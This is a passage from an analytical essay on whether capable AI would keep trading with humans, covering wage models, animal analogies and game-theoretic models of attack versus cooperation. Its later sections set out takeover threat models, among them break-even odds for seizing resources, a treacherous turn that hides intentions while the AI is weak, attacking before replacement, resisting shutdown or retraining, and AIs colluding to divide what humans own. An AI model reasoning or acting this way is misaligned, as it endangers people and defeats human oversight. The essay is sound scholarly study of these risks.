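The same essay makes a better objection, that people doing a job usually work with something valuable, such as a delivery van or a patient's body, and an AI might get a better result with it. Suppose one human repair in fifty wrecks a machine worth 500 programs. The average loss is then ten programs per repair, twice the most a repair could be worth to the AI, so the AI should turn down the person's help even if it is free.

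The example also leaves out the resources needed to keep the person alive. Food, heat and housing take land and energy that could be used for other things. Suppose the resources that keep one person alive for a day could instead run the AI for an extra tenth of a day.

| | Repairs if the land and energy support a person | Repairs if they support the AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI at its original speed | 4 | 2 |
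| AI ten times as fast | 4 | 20 |

At first, anyone who controls the land and only wants repairs should use it to feed the person. Once the AI is more than twice as fast, they should give it to the AI instead. Yet comparative advantage is the same in both rows, because the AI still gives up five programs per repair and the person gives up a quarter of one. The two can still gain by trading if both exist, but feeding the person now takes land that would produce more repairs if the AI had it.

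How each person fares depends on how much land they own. Someone with enough to live on can stay there and keep trading, and someone with more can rent out the rest and do very well. But a person who owns nothing earns at most four repairs a day, and has to outbid an AI for land and energy that the AI could use to make 20 repairs.

Smith acknowledges that the owners of AI systems might bid up the price of energy until people could no longer afford fuel or even food, though he expects that governments would step in. *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies* replies that this is a different argument from the one he started with. He may be right about governments, but people would then depend on politics for protection because market forces would no longer provide it.

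All this assumes that the AI respects property. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses*, a post on the forum LessWrong, explains why that matters. Ricardo showed that two countries do at least as well by trading as they would on their own, but that comparison is useful only if being left alone is an option. The post imagines a "Mirror Universe" in which the dictator of England conquers Portugal. He should still use comparative advantage to decide who makes the wine and who makes the cloth, since that gets him the most of both. But the Portuguese must work for him or die, so whether they benefit depends entirely on what he wants for them.

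A slave owner can benefit from comparative advantage as much as a trader can. Yudkowsky points to the European settlement of the Americas, where the inhabitants' labour wasn't necessarily worth more to the settlers than their land. Europeans gained from trading with Native Americans for goods such as furs and deerskins, but they often gained more by taking their land. Whether an AI would also gain more by taking from humans than by trading with them depends on its chance of winning and on what it could lose in the attempt.

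### Horses

Horses are the usual example of workers who were no longer worth feeding once machines could do their jobs. In *A Farewell to Alms* (2007), the economic historian Gregory Clark reports that the number of working horses in Britain peaked at 3.25 million in 1901 and fell below two million by 1924, after the internal combustion engine spread. Clark notes that all the horses could have kept their jobs at a low enough wage, but that wage would not have paid for their feed or for raising foals to replace them.

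Yudkowsky argues that comparative advantage oversimplifies by assuming that everyone's labour will continue to exist. He uses horses as an example, writing that "It's not always profitable to pay horses enough hay for them to live on."

*Why comparative advantage does not help horses* agrees that the theory of comparative advantage offers horses no protection, but argues that this is because the theory never applied to them, not because it failed. Horses never traded with anyone. They didn't own their labour or the fields their hay came from, and they couldn't decline an offer and go back to living by themselves.

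This seems right, and it means the comparison with horses fits some futures better than others. People who keep their property and their votes would be in a much stronger position than horses, even if their wages fell to nothing, but people facing an AI that can take whatever it likes would be in much the same position as horses. People are also more adaptable than horses, but that only helps while there are still roles for them to adapt to.

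Horses have survived, but their numbers have fallen by about 40% worldwide since 1890 and by about 90% in Europe, according to Our World in Data. In rich countries, people keep most of the remaining horses because they enjoy riding them, racing them or having them around, rather than for haulage.

### Wages when machines can do every job

Seb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, built a small web tool that illustrates comparative advantage by dividing work between ten people and ten AIs. It finds useful jobs for the people even when the AIs are better at everything. Krier acknowledged that this isn't enough to ensure that people flourish. Critics pointed out that the tool calculates which division of work produces the most, not what anyone earns. They also objected to fixing the number of AIs at ten, since companies can build AIs far faster than parents can raise children. A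 model has to include wages and a growing stock of machines before it can be used to predict pay.

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) divides all human work into tiny tasks and ranks them by how much computing power a machine needs to do them. Over time, machines become able to do increasingly complex tasks. The tasks complement one another, so doing a lot of one doesn't make up for a shortage of another.

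Automation then affects wages in two opposite ways. It makes the whole economy more productive, which raises the value of whatever people still do. It also pushes workers into the tasks that are left, which makes their labour less scarce. The first effect is stronger at the beginning and the second is stronger near the end, so wages rise and then fall if the stock of machines stays the same. Labour loses its scarcity entirely once the automated share of tasks reaches

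K / (K + L),

where K is the amount of capital (machines, buildings and computers) and L is the amount of labour, in units that do equal work. With equal amounts of each, this happens when machines can do half of all tasks. With ten times as much capital as labour, it happens at about 91%. In one of their examples with that much capital, total wages rise steeply until machines can do about 80% of tasks, and soon afterwards they drop by about 85%. Beyond the threshold, a unit of labour earns exactly what a unit of capital earns, because either can do the job.

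Something similar may have happened to horses. Their numbers in Britain peaked about seventy years after the first steam railways, probably because trains carried goods only between stations and horses still had to haul them the rest of the way.

In reality, the stock of machines doesn't stay the same. Higher returns lead people to invest, and more machines make the remaining human tasks more valuable again, so Korinek and Suh describe a race between automation and investment. Suppose some tasks are so complex that machines never get through all of them, and that each year machines take over a fixed percentage of those still left. With the parameter values that Korinek and Suh use in their simulations, their formulas give the following results in the long run:

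| Remaining tasks automated each year | Yearly growth in wages |
|---|---|
| 1% | 2% |
| 9% | 18% |
| 12% | 12% |
| 15% | 6% |
| more than 18% | none, after falling to the level of capital |

Faster automation is good for workers up to a rate of 9% a year. Above 18% a year, investment can't keep up. The numbers depend on parameters nobody knows for an economy like this, but the pattern shows why optimists and pessimists can't settle the matter by saying that AI will be very productive.

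If there is a limit to how complex human tasks are, machines eventually do all of them, and wages fall to the return on capital no matter how much people invest. In a simulation where full automation takes 20 years, wages grow a little and then collapse before it is complete. When it takes five years, wages collapse after about three. In another simulation, AI quickly automates a large share of work but leaves a long tail of difficult tasks. Wages also collapse in this case, but start to recover around the ninth year as investment catches up.

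In the simulations, "collapse" means that wages fall from about 1.4, the level implied by the starting values, to a floor of 0.5. Workers lose nearly two-thirds of their pay while the economy grows by 18% a year.

The outlook is worse if production also needs something that nobody can make more of, such as land, minerals or sunlight. The shortage eventually stops capital from growing, so automation always overtakes it, even if some tasks can only ever be done by people. When Korinek and Suh give minerals a tenth of the economy's income and automate tasks at the slow rate in the top row of the table, wages peak after about ten years, and labour is no longer scarce after 25. Society could slow this down by reserving what Korinek and Suh call nostalgic jobs, such as those of priests and judges, for people. That works because people want other people to do these jobs, a preference that an AI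 indifferent to people would not share.

### Paid well and not missed

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, asks what happens in the very long run if AI can do every kind of work and computing power keeps growing without limit. He distinguishes bottleneck work, which must expand for the economy to keep growing, from supplementary work, which doesn't have to. Producing energy is probably bottleneck work, while live music is probably supplementary. He shows that computers end up doing at least part of every kind of bottleneck work, but may leave some supplementary work entirely to people.

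The AIs don't leave any of the essential jobs to people because, as Restrepo explains, complete specialisation can't last when one side keeps growing. If the AIs did all the programming and people did all the repairs, there would soon be vast numbers of programs and the same few repairs, so some of the AIs would have to start doing repairs too. This seems to contradict Ricardo, but in his own example only one of the two countries has to specialise. A country that is big enough makes both goods, and what it gives up to make each sets the price.

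In the earlier example, suppose thousands of AIs compete for repairs and each can do its own. The price of a repair then rises to five programs, the most that any of them would pay. The person now gets ten programs for two repairs, rather than two programs, and so receives the entire gain from the trade. The AIs gain nothing and would be no worse off if the person stopped doing repairs.

Restrepo's formula for wages generalises this. A worker whose job computers also do earns

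wage = A × (computing power needed to replace the worker),

where A is what one more unit of computing power adds to output. Workers in jobs that computers leave alone earn less than this, because otherwise it would pay to automate them. So wages never fall to zero, but they stop growing once A has settled down, while the economy grows along with the supply of computing power.

The share of income that goes to workers therefore falls towards zero. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain does up to 10¹⁸ operations per second, that all the computers in the world could do about 10²¹ in 2023, and that the total might one day reach 10⁵⁴. If pay is proportional to computing power, eight billion people would eventually earn less than one part in 10²⁶ of all income. He writes that "we would not be missed" in such a world, whereas the economy would collapse if half of us stopped working today.

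He also proves that workers as a group would earn at least as much as they did before AI. A small, representative group of workers could move to a zone without AI and go on producing what they used to. If they could produce more there than they earn outside, the economy would gain by moving them. A competitive economy has already made all such gains, so they must earn at least as much outside as they could produce in the zone.

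Restrepo's proof assumes that computing power and human skill are the only scarce inputs, and he acknowledges that it breaks down if the zone has to compete with AI for anything else. Like Ricardo's theorem, it depends on people having the option to be left alone with the means to make a living. In *Discussion*, a response to the paper, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) consider the benefit to workers "much less assured." They point out that materials, space and energy may remain scarce, and that Restrepo compares full automation with no automation at all, whereas workers would be starting from today's partly automated economy. In the past, wages have fallen when machines took over the most expert parts of a job.

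Restrepo argues that even if land is scarce, the combined income from wages, land and other scarce inputs would still rise, and people own the land. This would benefit landowners, but it would do little for someone who has only labour to sell unless the landowners share their gains.

Neither model includes a minimum that people need to survive, but it is fairly easy to add one to Restrepo's formula. Suppose that the land and energy that keep a person alive could instead supply c units of computing power. In a competitive market, nobody would sell them for less than A × c. The wage therefore covers the person's upkeep only if

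computing power needed to replace the worker ≥ c.

A has dropped out of the condition, so the economy's overall productivity doesn't affect it. Like the repairs table, the condition compares two ways of using the same land and energy. Better algorithms make the left side smaller because they need less computing power to do a person's job. More efficient chips make the right side larger because the same energy runs more of them. Better farming has the opposite effect by reducing the land and energy that people need, but it can't reduce the energy that a human body uses. There is also no obvious reason for computers to stop improving at a point that suits us.

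### Cooperating out of self-interest

Some writers have argued that a capable agent would have reason to cooperate in any case. In his 2006 lecture *Ethics for Machines*, J. Storrs Hall expected evolution to favour machines that look after their own interests, but thought such a machine might still want to be a moral agent for its own good. His evidence was a set of tournaments run by the political scientist Robert Axelrod, in which computer programs repeatedly chose whether to cooperate with or exploit each other. A simple program called Tit for Tat won by cooperating at first and then copying its opponent's previous move.

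This worked because of how Axelrod scored the game. Each player got three points per round if both cooperated and one point if both tried to exploit each other. A player who exploited a cooperator got five. Exploiting Tit for Tat therefore gained two points once, then lost two points in every later round until both players cooperated again.

The programs in the tournament cooperated because of the threat of retaliation, and they all had the same power to retaliate. The result is therefore a good argument for cooperation among AIs of similar strength, but a much weaker one for an AI's cooperation with people who can no longer retaliate effectively.

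Hall also gave a reason for optimism that didn't depend on retaliation. In *The Age of Virtuous Machines*, a chapter of his book *Beyond AI*, he argued that people have become better because they have become smarter, so even smarter machines should end up with better morals than ours. This contradicts Bostrom's orthogonality thesis. If Hall is right, such machines would care about people for their own sake, and people's usefulness wouldn't matter much.

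In *Discovering the Foundations of a Universal System of Ethics* (2008), the AI researcher Mark Waser tried to give cooperation a firmer basis and presented such a system as a road to safe AI. He proposed that ethics is an attractor for intelligent behaviour, meaning a pattern that intelligent agents tend to settle into whatever their starting point. He was more cautious in a later paper, *Implementing a Safe "Seed" Self*, where he defined morality as suppressing or regulating selfishness and discussed giving machines moral emotions that they couldn't modify. There would be less need to lock in cooperation this way if it were in a powerful machine's interest anyway.

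### Ants and mosquitoes

People who doubt that AI would trade with us often say that we don't trade with ants. *We don't trade with ants* (Grace, 2023) argues that most people are wrong to assume that ants have nothing we want, or that we could simply take it if they did. Ants could clean the insides of pipes, check walls for smoke, chase other insects off crops and mend cracks too small for our fingers. We can't get this work by force, because killing ants doesn't get it done.

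Grace estimates what it would cost to hire ants to clean floors. A million ants eat about two kilograms of food a day, or around $3 worth of sugar, so $5 a day might be a fair wage. A colony of meat ants can strip a small animal in a few weeks, which works out at about 70 grams a day, and the crumbs on the floor of a small cafeteria probably weigh less than that. A human cleaner charges around $35 an hour, so the ants would be much cheaper, and they would be better at other jobs than at sweeping floors.

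According to Grace, we don't hire ants because we can't tell them what we want or what we would give them in return. Ants may also lack the concepts and memory to keep a promise for five minutes. These obstacles don't apply to people and AI systems, which can talk to each other. Even simple communication could be useful, since telling ants to "go over there and we won't kill you" could do a great deal of good.

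In *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, a podcast episode about Restrepo's paper, Benzell and Fradkin suggest that his model could formalize the case for trading with ants. However capable an AI is, time it spends on one task is unavailable for others, so a worker who saves it some time is worth something.

Grace is persuasive about ants, but animals that we can communicate with are a less encouraging comparison. Dogs and horses are useful to us because they understand quite a lot of what we want, yet this gives them no say in how we use them. Instead of trading with them, we mostly own them and decide what they eat and whether they breed.

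A similar argument applies to mosquitoes. Suppose we could offer them a steady supply of stored cattle blood in return for never biting anyone again. They would eat well, and we would be rid of malaria. People would probably take the deal even if they cared nothing about mosquitoes, because wiping them out would be difficult and might damage ecosystems. We can't make this trade because we can't reach an agreement with mosquitoes, and the difference in power has little to do with it. Technology may eventually make mosquitoes easier to exterminate, but it could also make stored blood cheaper, so extermination won't necessarily become the better option.

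This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the strong never have a reason to pay the weak. But the payments never end, whereas extermination only has to happen once. If a year's supply of blood costs 1 and extermination costs 50, extermination is cheaper for anyone who plans more than 50 years ahead. If progress halves both costs, the break-even point is still 50 years.

An AI would also give up more to keep people than we would to keep mosquitoes. Stored blood may get cheaper every year, but the land and energy that people use become more valuable to an AI as it finds better uses for them. The mosquitoes in this story are given blood because they are a threat rather than in return for work, so they have something to trade only as long as they can bite.

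### Which goes first?

As an AI becomes more capable, it gets better at communicating with other creatures and at doing without them. It might be able to communicate with ants well before it can do without their help. Grace wonders whether AI systems will want to trade with ants for longer than with us, since they could probably work out how to talk to ants, and ants can do things that neither people nor human-like machines can.

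Today's AI systems can already understand ordinary requests and make themselves understood, so most of the communication barrier between them and people is gone. Further progress can't improve our position much in that respect, but it can still greatly reduce the need for our work. Grace accepts this and expects that AI systems will eventually have less use for us than we would have for ants that could talk.

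The communication barrier could conceivably come back. An AI that thought a million times as fast as a person would experience a one-minute conversation as lasting nearly two years, but it could leave the conversation to a small part of itself and do other things. A more serious difficulty is that the AI might want help with something no person could understand, just as an ant couldn't understand a request to look out for tax fraud. Even then, it could break the job into simple pieces, as long as the pieces were worth more than the effort of dividing it.

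How long people would remain worth hiring depends on which abilities AI systems acquire first. Grace points out that AI systems may become very powerful well before they can do everything that people do, in which case we might keep a variety of niche uses for some time. People would then have work to offer even an AI that could overpower them. Alternatively, AI systems could take over nearly all paid work while governments can still switch them off, leaving people with little to sell but still able to refuse to be displaced.

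## When does taking by force pay better than cooperating?

An AI that no longer needed people's work might still leave them alone because attacking them would be too risky. Any agent that can either cooperate with others or take what they have faces the same choice. Let p be the chance that an attack succeeds, T the value to the agent of succeeding, F the value of whatever failure would leave it with, and C the value of cooperating instead. Attacking pays better if

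pT + (1 − p)F > C.

Rearranged, this means that attacking pays if p is higher than a break-even chance of

(C − F) / (T − F).

Suppose cooperation is worth 60, victory 100 and defeat nothing. The agent should then attack only if its chance of winning is above 60%. The table changes one value at a time.

| | C | T | F | Break-even chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 60 | 100 | 0 | 60% |
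| Bigger prize | 60 | 150 | 0 | 40% |
| Better cooperation | 90 | 100 | 0 | 90% |
| Worse cooperation | 30 | 100 | 0 | 30% |
| Milder defeat | 60 | 100 | 40 | 33% |

An agent with an even chance of winning would cooperate with the starting values. It would attack if the prize grew to 150, if the value of cooperating fell to 30, or if it still had 40 after losing.

### What capability moves

A more capable agent usually has a better chance of winning, provided that its victims haven't improved as much. It can also do more with what it captures, so T rises, and it may lose less if it fails, for instance because it has hidden copies of itself. These changes favour attacking, but C rises too, because the agent can do more with what it already owns. If C, T and F all double, the break-even chance doesn't change.

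A simple model helps to separate these effects. Say that the agent owns a share s of all resources, could make a units of whatever it wants if it had all of them, and gains g from trade. Cooperating is then worth sa + g. A war destroys a share d of all resources, so victory is worth (1 − d)a, and defeat leaves the agent with nothing. The break-even chance is

(s + g/a) / (1 − d).

Suppose an agent owns 20% of everything and gains 30 from trade, and war would destroy 10% of everything. If a is 100, the agent needs a 56% chance of winning for war to pay as well as trade. If a is 1,000, it needs only 26%, and however high a rises, the figure never falls below 22%. If the gain from trade stays about the same size as a rises, as it did in the repairs example when the AI became ten times as fast, it protects people less and less. People are still protected by the agent's risk of losing the 20%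 it already owns.

An AI that owns very little is more dangerous than an equally strong one that owns a lot. With 1% of all resources, it would attack even if its chance of winning were only slightly above 1%. With 95%, it would never attack, because the war would destroy more than the 5% it could gain. This is only partly reassuring, since people would by then have just that 5%, and a more capable agent could probably fight with less destruction.

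### Odds of one in fifty thousand

In the post *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI*, the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong describes a person who uses 10,000 joules of energy to make either a hamburger or a cat video, and an AI that uses 5 joules for a hamburger and 20 for a video. If the person swaps a video for two hamburgers, both gain, because the AI gets the video for 10 joules instead of 20 and the person gets the hamburgers for 10,000 joules instead of 20,000.

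But the AI could make 500 videos with the energy the person uses for one. Armstrong supposes that the person could make 100 videos a day and that the universe will last only one day. Seizing the person's energy would then let the AI make 50,000 videos, and he concludes that it would try even with a 1 in 50,000 chance of success. He adds that it would accept worse odds if the universe lasted longer or if the AI became more efficient.

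At one in fifty thousand, the expected prize is a single video, so that figure is right only if the AI gives up almost nothing by trying. But by Armstrong's own numbers, each swap saves the AI 10 joules, or half a video, so a day of trade is worth 50 videos. If a failed attack ended the trade and did no other harm, the AI would need at least a one-in-a-thousand chance of success for attacking to be worthwhile.

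Losing the trade is also a very mild penalty. If people instead switched off an agent that rebelled and failed, it would lose everything it could have made that day with its own energy.

| The AI's own energy, compared with the person's | Break-even chance if failure costs it everything |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1.1% |
| 10% | 9.2% |
| the same | 50% |

Armstrong's remark about a longer universe also depends on what failure costs. Over a thousand days, the prize and the lost trade both grow a thousandfold, so the chance of success needed to break even doesn't change. It falls only if the penalty stays fixed while the prize grows, as a fine would. Armstrong is right about efficiency if failure costs only the trade, since an AI ten times as efficient at both jobs would then attack at a one in ten thousand chance of success. But if the AI had as much energy as the person and stood to lose it all, its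 break-even chance would still be about 50%.

His example also assumes that the AI can divert every joule to making videos, that fighting uses up nothing, and that the fifty-thousandth video is worth as much as the first. In a note, he explains that nations don't behave like his AI because much of a country's value is in its people and infrastructure, which an invader would have to win over and rebuild. Nations are also averse to risk and seldom better than their neighbours at everything. These corrections don't change his main conclusion that comparative advantage gives an AI a reason to trade if something else already stops it from taking, but the trade adds little security.

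### Biding its time

Shulman (2010) argued in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks* that Omohundro's drives are less threatening in an AI that might be able to defeat humanity but can't be confident of it. Such an AI is less likely to win if it attacks, so it also has less motive to attack. Its choice depends on how the expected value of cooperating compares with the values of successful and failed aggression.

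Lowering AIs' chance of winning reduces both the number that attack and the share of attacks that succeed. Suppose a hundred AIs have different goals, and their break-even chances (the chance of winning above which an AI does better by attacking than by cooperating) are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. If each had a 90% chance of winning, about 90 would attack and 81 would succeed. If each had a 30% chance, about 30 would attack and 9 would succeed, so cutting the chance of winning to a third cuts the number of successful attacks to a ninth.

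Shulman also suggested building AIs whose demands people could satisfy with few resources. If cooperation gives an AI 99% of the value it would get by taking over, and failure would leave it with nothing, it should attack only when it is more than 99% sure of winning. This strongly deters an AI that has real doubts about the outcome, but it wouldn't deter one that is almost certain it would win.

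The same drives can therefore produce years of good behaviour and then an attack, which Bostrom called a treacherous turn in *Superintelligence*. While an AI is weak, it cooperates, and may cooperate better as it becomes more intelligent. Once it is strong enough, it attacks without warning and begins to remake the world to fit the goals it had all along. In the inequality, this happens when p rises past the break-even chance. It could also happen with p unchanged, if C fell because the AI found substitutes for human help.

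Deception makes a treacherous turn easier, but it isn't essential. An AI could honestly say that it will cooperate only as long as cooperation suits it. People would probably switch off an AI that said so, which gives it a reason to keep quiet. A weak AI's good behaviour is therefore poor evidence of how it would behave if it were strong, because an AI that cares about people and one that is waiting to turn on them would both cooperate while weak.

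Even when an attack is worth more to an AI than cooperation, waiting can be better still. Suppose it has a 50% chance of winning now and will have a 90% chance in a year, victory is worth 100, and cooperation brings it almost nothing. If there is a 20% chance that a newer model replaces it first, waiting is worth 72 and attacking now is worth 50. If the chance of replacement is 50%, waiting is worth only 45, so attacking now is better. Companies that replace their models quickly might therefore see more failed attempts and fewer successful ones.

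### When an AI can hardly lose

The inequality applies only to an agent that makes plans, compares them and follows the best one. In *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2024) sets out what else must be true for an AI to rationally try to take over the world.

Some of his conditions concern how the AI acts. It must be able to plan, its behaviour must come from its planning, and it must stick to its plans. It must also consider taking over. Someone going to fetch a coffee doesn't normally think of conquering the world to make sure of getting it, and would reject the plan at once if they did. Other conditions concern what the AI wants. It must care about some outcome in the world over a period long enough to gain power and use it. For example, an AI that has to deliver the coffee within five minutes gains nothing from a takeover that takes a month.

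Carlsmith then lists five things that affect whether an attempt is worthwhile: how satisfied the AI is with its best peaceful option, how much it wants the world it would get by winning, how much it minds what it must do to win, how likely it is to succeed, and how much it dislikes failing. Four of them correspond to C, T, p and F. The remaining one, which he calls inhibition, is like a person's refusal to steal from a bank even though they would like the money. If I is the strength of the inhibition, the test becomes

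p(T − I) + (1 − p)F > C.

With the starting values of 60, 100 and 0, an AI with an inhibition of 40 gains nothing by attacking, even if it is certain to win.

In a later essay, Carlsmith illustrates the framework with an employee who could hack her company's payment system. She has an even chance of getting away with about $10 million, but would have to abandon her normal life and go on the run. If she valued keeping her job at $3 million and being caught at minus $5 million (my figures), the theft would be worth $2.5 million on average. That is less than the job is worth to her, so she should keep it, even before counting her dislike of stealing or living under a false name.

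T must also be the value of the world the AI would actually get. Carlsmith points out that you might want to rule a peaceful, flourishing kingdom, but not the same kingdom after a nuclear war. If the AI can win only by destroying most of what it would gain, T may well be lower than C.

Most of these complications disappear if the AI has what Bostrom called a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in technology and other things large enough for complete world domination. Carlsmith considers a somewhat stronger case, in which an AI could take over very easily and in many different ways. Such an AI doesn't have to worry about failure, and its inhibitions restrain it less because it can probably find a method they don't rule out. An AI that won't lie, for example, might be able to take over without saying anything false. Its choice then depends on whether it would get even slightly more from ruling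 the world than from its best peaceful option.

Carlsmith thinks the classic arguments for catastrophe rely heavily on this premise, often without stating it. For weaker AIs, every term in the inequality matters, and people can influence many of them by changing what an AI wants or what it can do. This seems right, and it helps explain why people who picture different AIs disagree so sharply about instrumental convergence. But an AI can be dangerous well before it has a decisive advantage. If its break-even chance is 30%, it does better by using force once its chance of winning is slightly above 30%.

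### Peace through contracts

So far we have considered only the AI's choice. People can attack too, by shutting an AI down or retraining it to have other goals, and each side's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) model this as a game between humanity and an AI of roughly human ability whose goals differ from ours. Under present law, the AI belongs to a company and owns nothing, so s is zero in the model above. If a company's AI shares 40% of its goals, the company has a strong incentive to replace it with one that shares 80%, and the AI has a strong incentive to resist.

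| | People attack | People leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, people 0 |
| AI leaves people alone | AI 0, people 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. If people attack, the AI gets 1,000 by fighting back and nothing by holding back. If people leave it alone, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back. Both sides therefore attack and get 1,000 each, when they could have had 3,000 each. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Salib and Goldstein argue that legal penalties wouldn't help, because the AI already expects people to shut it down and no penalty could be worse than that.

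They also consider giving the AI a right not to be shut down while people still make it work for them. Suppose this gives the AI 1,500 for obeying and people 3,500 for exploiting it. The AI now does better by obeying than by fighting, and people do better by exploiting it than by leaving it alone. The result is a kind of peace, but a fragile one. If a one-sided attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, the two sides would still be in a prisoner's dilemma, but no transfer could end it. People would have to give up at least 1,000 to make obedience worthwhile, and would then have less than the 3,000 they could get by leaving the AI alone.

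An AI also could not rely on people to respect such a right as its abilities grew. The stronger side has a reason to attack a rising rival while it still has the advantage. Political scientists call this the Thucydides trap, after the Greek historian who blamed the Peloponnesian War on Sparta's fear of Athens's growing power.

Salib and Goldstein propose letting AIs make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them. An agreement between humans and AIs not to destroy each other would be worthless, since nobody would be left to enforce it. But courts could enforce small bargains, such as an hour of computing power in exchange for help with a vaccine. In their model, each bargain is worth 3 to each side. After 1,667 bargains, each side has earned 5,001, which is more than it could have won by attacking.

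| | People attack | People trade |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, people 0 |
| AI trades | AI 0, people 5,000 | more than 5,000 each |

This reduces the danger but doesn't remove it. If either side expects the other to attack, its best reply is still to attack, because it would get 1,000 by fighting and nothing by staying peaceful. War and trade are now both stable outcomes, so each side will choose trade only if it trusts the other enough. If trade will eventually be worth 6,000 to the AI, it should trade as long as it thinks the chance of people attacking is below 50%. If trade will be worth 10,000, it can accept a chance of up to 83%. Courts and a long record of kept promises could help by giving both sides reason to expect peace.

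The result also depends on how patient the agent is. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting and say that including it would generally just increase the number of bargains needed. That holds only if the discount is tiny. If an agent values each bargain at a fraction δ of the one before, an endless series is worth 3 / (1 − δ), which exceeds 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994. An agent that strikes a bargain every day can therefore discount the future by up to about 20% a year and still prefer trade, but the limit falls to 0.06% a year if it strikes only one bargain a year. The discount also includes the risk that trade will end, whether through an attack by the other side or for some other reason. And if both sides know which bargain will be the last, they have reason to attack just before it, then just before the one before that, and so on back to the first.

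A more serious problem with the model is that traders earn 3 every round forever, while the winner of a war collects 5,000 once. An AI that had seized everything would presumably keep producing. If the captured resources let it make 4 more per round than it could without them, it would never be better off trading for 3, no matter how many rounds there were. The 5,000 could be meant to cover everything the winner will ever make, but then it is unclear why the same resources would yield unlimited wealth when two parties share them.

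Salib and Goldstein accept that their result fails if people have nothing left to sell. Trading resources can keep the peace only until each resource belongs to whoever values it most. After that, peace depends on human work being worth something to the AI. They think it might be, even if the AI is better at everything, as long as people don't use up the resource that limits the AI. An AI short of computer chips could pay people in energy to look after its servers, but an AI short of energy would do better to take over the power stations and, in their words, "let humans starve in the dark." Even a chip shortage may not protect people for long, since a capable AI could use land, energy and materials to build more chip factories.

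They therefore limit their claim to AIs of moderate power, which they define broadly. They have little to offer against an AI that can reliably overpower humanity, since it may need nothing from people and risk nothing by attacking them. They also cite evidence that trade reduces violence between people. Indian cities with a long history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today, and in an experiment, Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. These findings are good reasons to expect trade to calm relations between groups that can hurt each other, but they are much weaker evidence about a group that could wipe out the other at no risk.

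### Wolves, bees and jellyfish

A more hopeful argument, which doesn't depend on courts, is that powerful creatures with conflicting interests seldom try to exterminate one another. In Ethiopia, wolves wander among gelada monkeys without eating their young, apparently because the monkeys' presence makes it easier to catch rodents. We could do great harm to bees, but we look after them because they pollinate our crops. Swimmers mostly avoid jellyfish, and hardly anyone thinks about plankton. If such behavior is so common, perhaps we should expect an AI with strange goals to cooperate with us, avoid us or ignore us too.

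On this view, greater capability doesn't make extermination more likely. If attacking and avoiding become easier at the same rate, the choice between them may not change. For example, a machine that could kill every jellyfish in the sea might also make it easy for swimmers to avoid them. This is a fair reply to anyone who argues that an AI would want to destroy people just because it could.

But the animal examples also fit the inequality, and they show how easily the answer could change. The wolves spare the young monkeys because rodents are the better meal. If the monkeys stopped being useful for hunting, C would fall. Bees would have less protection if machines pollinated crops more cheaply. Humans have also wiped out many rainforest species without hostility, because they wanted the land. We learn little from counting the species we ignore unless we also ask how many of them depend on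 something we want. People depend on land, sunlight and energy, which could serve almost any goal.

Peaceful neighbours are safest when defending is much easier than attacking. Each extra digit in a random code makes it ten times as hard to guess, so a weak party can encrypt its files against a far stronger one. Such encryption would lower p however capable the attacker became. But it can't stop an attacker from seizing a field or a power station, and an attacker might force someone to reveal the code.

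### Bargains among machines

An agent's chance of winning a fight depends on its strength relative to its opponent's. Suppose that chance equals its share of the two sides' combined strength. Two equally strong AIs split resources worth 100, and a war would destroy resources worth 10. Each AI gets 50 by keeping the peace, while attacking gives it a one-in-two chance of winning the remaining 90, which is worth 45 on average. These values stay the same if both AIs become a hundred times as strong, so each still does better by bargaining than by attacking.

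Now suppose that people start out as strong as one AI and share the 100 equally with it, but only the AI becomes a hundred times as strong. Its chance of winning rises to 99%, so attacking is worth about 89 to it, more than the 50 it gets by sharing. War is still avoidable because it destroys things that both sides want. People could offer the AI 90 and keep 10, and both would be better off than if they had fought. People's share now depends mainly on how much damage a war would do. If better weapons allow the AI to win while destroying only 1, people can keep no more than about 2. If the AI continues to grow stronger, it can demand a larger share later.

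Several AIs might restrain each other better than people could restrain them. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* notes that an AI that needs help from others with different goals has to share the winnings. If an AI could win 90 by force alone or get 20 by cooperating, it breaks even at a 22% chance of success. If it has to split the prize equally with two partners, it gets only 30, and the break-even chance rises to 67%. But millions of AIs may not all be rivals, since Salib and Goldstein point out that copies with identical goals, if they can coordinate, are best described as a single decision-maker.

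In a comment on Carlsmith's essay, Matthew Barnett argues that he is less worried than most because violent takeover has downsides for whoever attempts it. He notes that almost nobody else fully shares his values, yet the rest of the world hasn't violently disempowered him. If powerful agents with different values always had reason to seize everything, there should have been far more attempts in history. He expects that AIs could instead accumulate almost all the wealth lawfully, which he doesn't regard as especially bad. The comparison is reassuring about AIs of similar strength living under common laws. But Barnett is safe from stronger neighbours largely because states protect him, and those states rely on the work, taxes and consent of people much like him.

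AIs might keep the peace with each other and still take from people. Suppose two AIs each own 45% of all resources and people own the remaining 10%. The AIs could avoid a ruinous war with each other and still gain 5% each by dividing up what people have. Similarly, the European powers met in Berlin in 1884 and 1885, without any African rulers, to agree on rules for claiming territory in Africa. They negotiated with one another because they were strong enough to fight each other.

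People would be more likely to be included in an alliance if their support could decide which side is stronger. If two AIs have strengths of 50 and 48 and people have a strength of 5, the weaker AI has reason to make people a good offer because it would be the stronger side with their help. If people's strength is only 1, they can't change which side is stronger and may get no offer. The weaker AI might also defend human property because it fears being robbed next. But a rule against robbing anyone who can fight back would give it the same protection, and that rule would cover every AI but not people.

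## Does looking further ahead turn other agents into obstacles?

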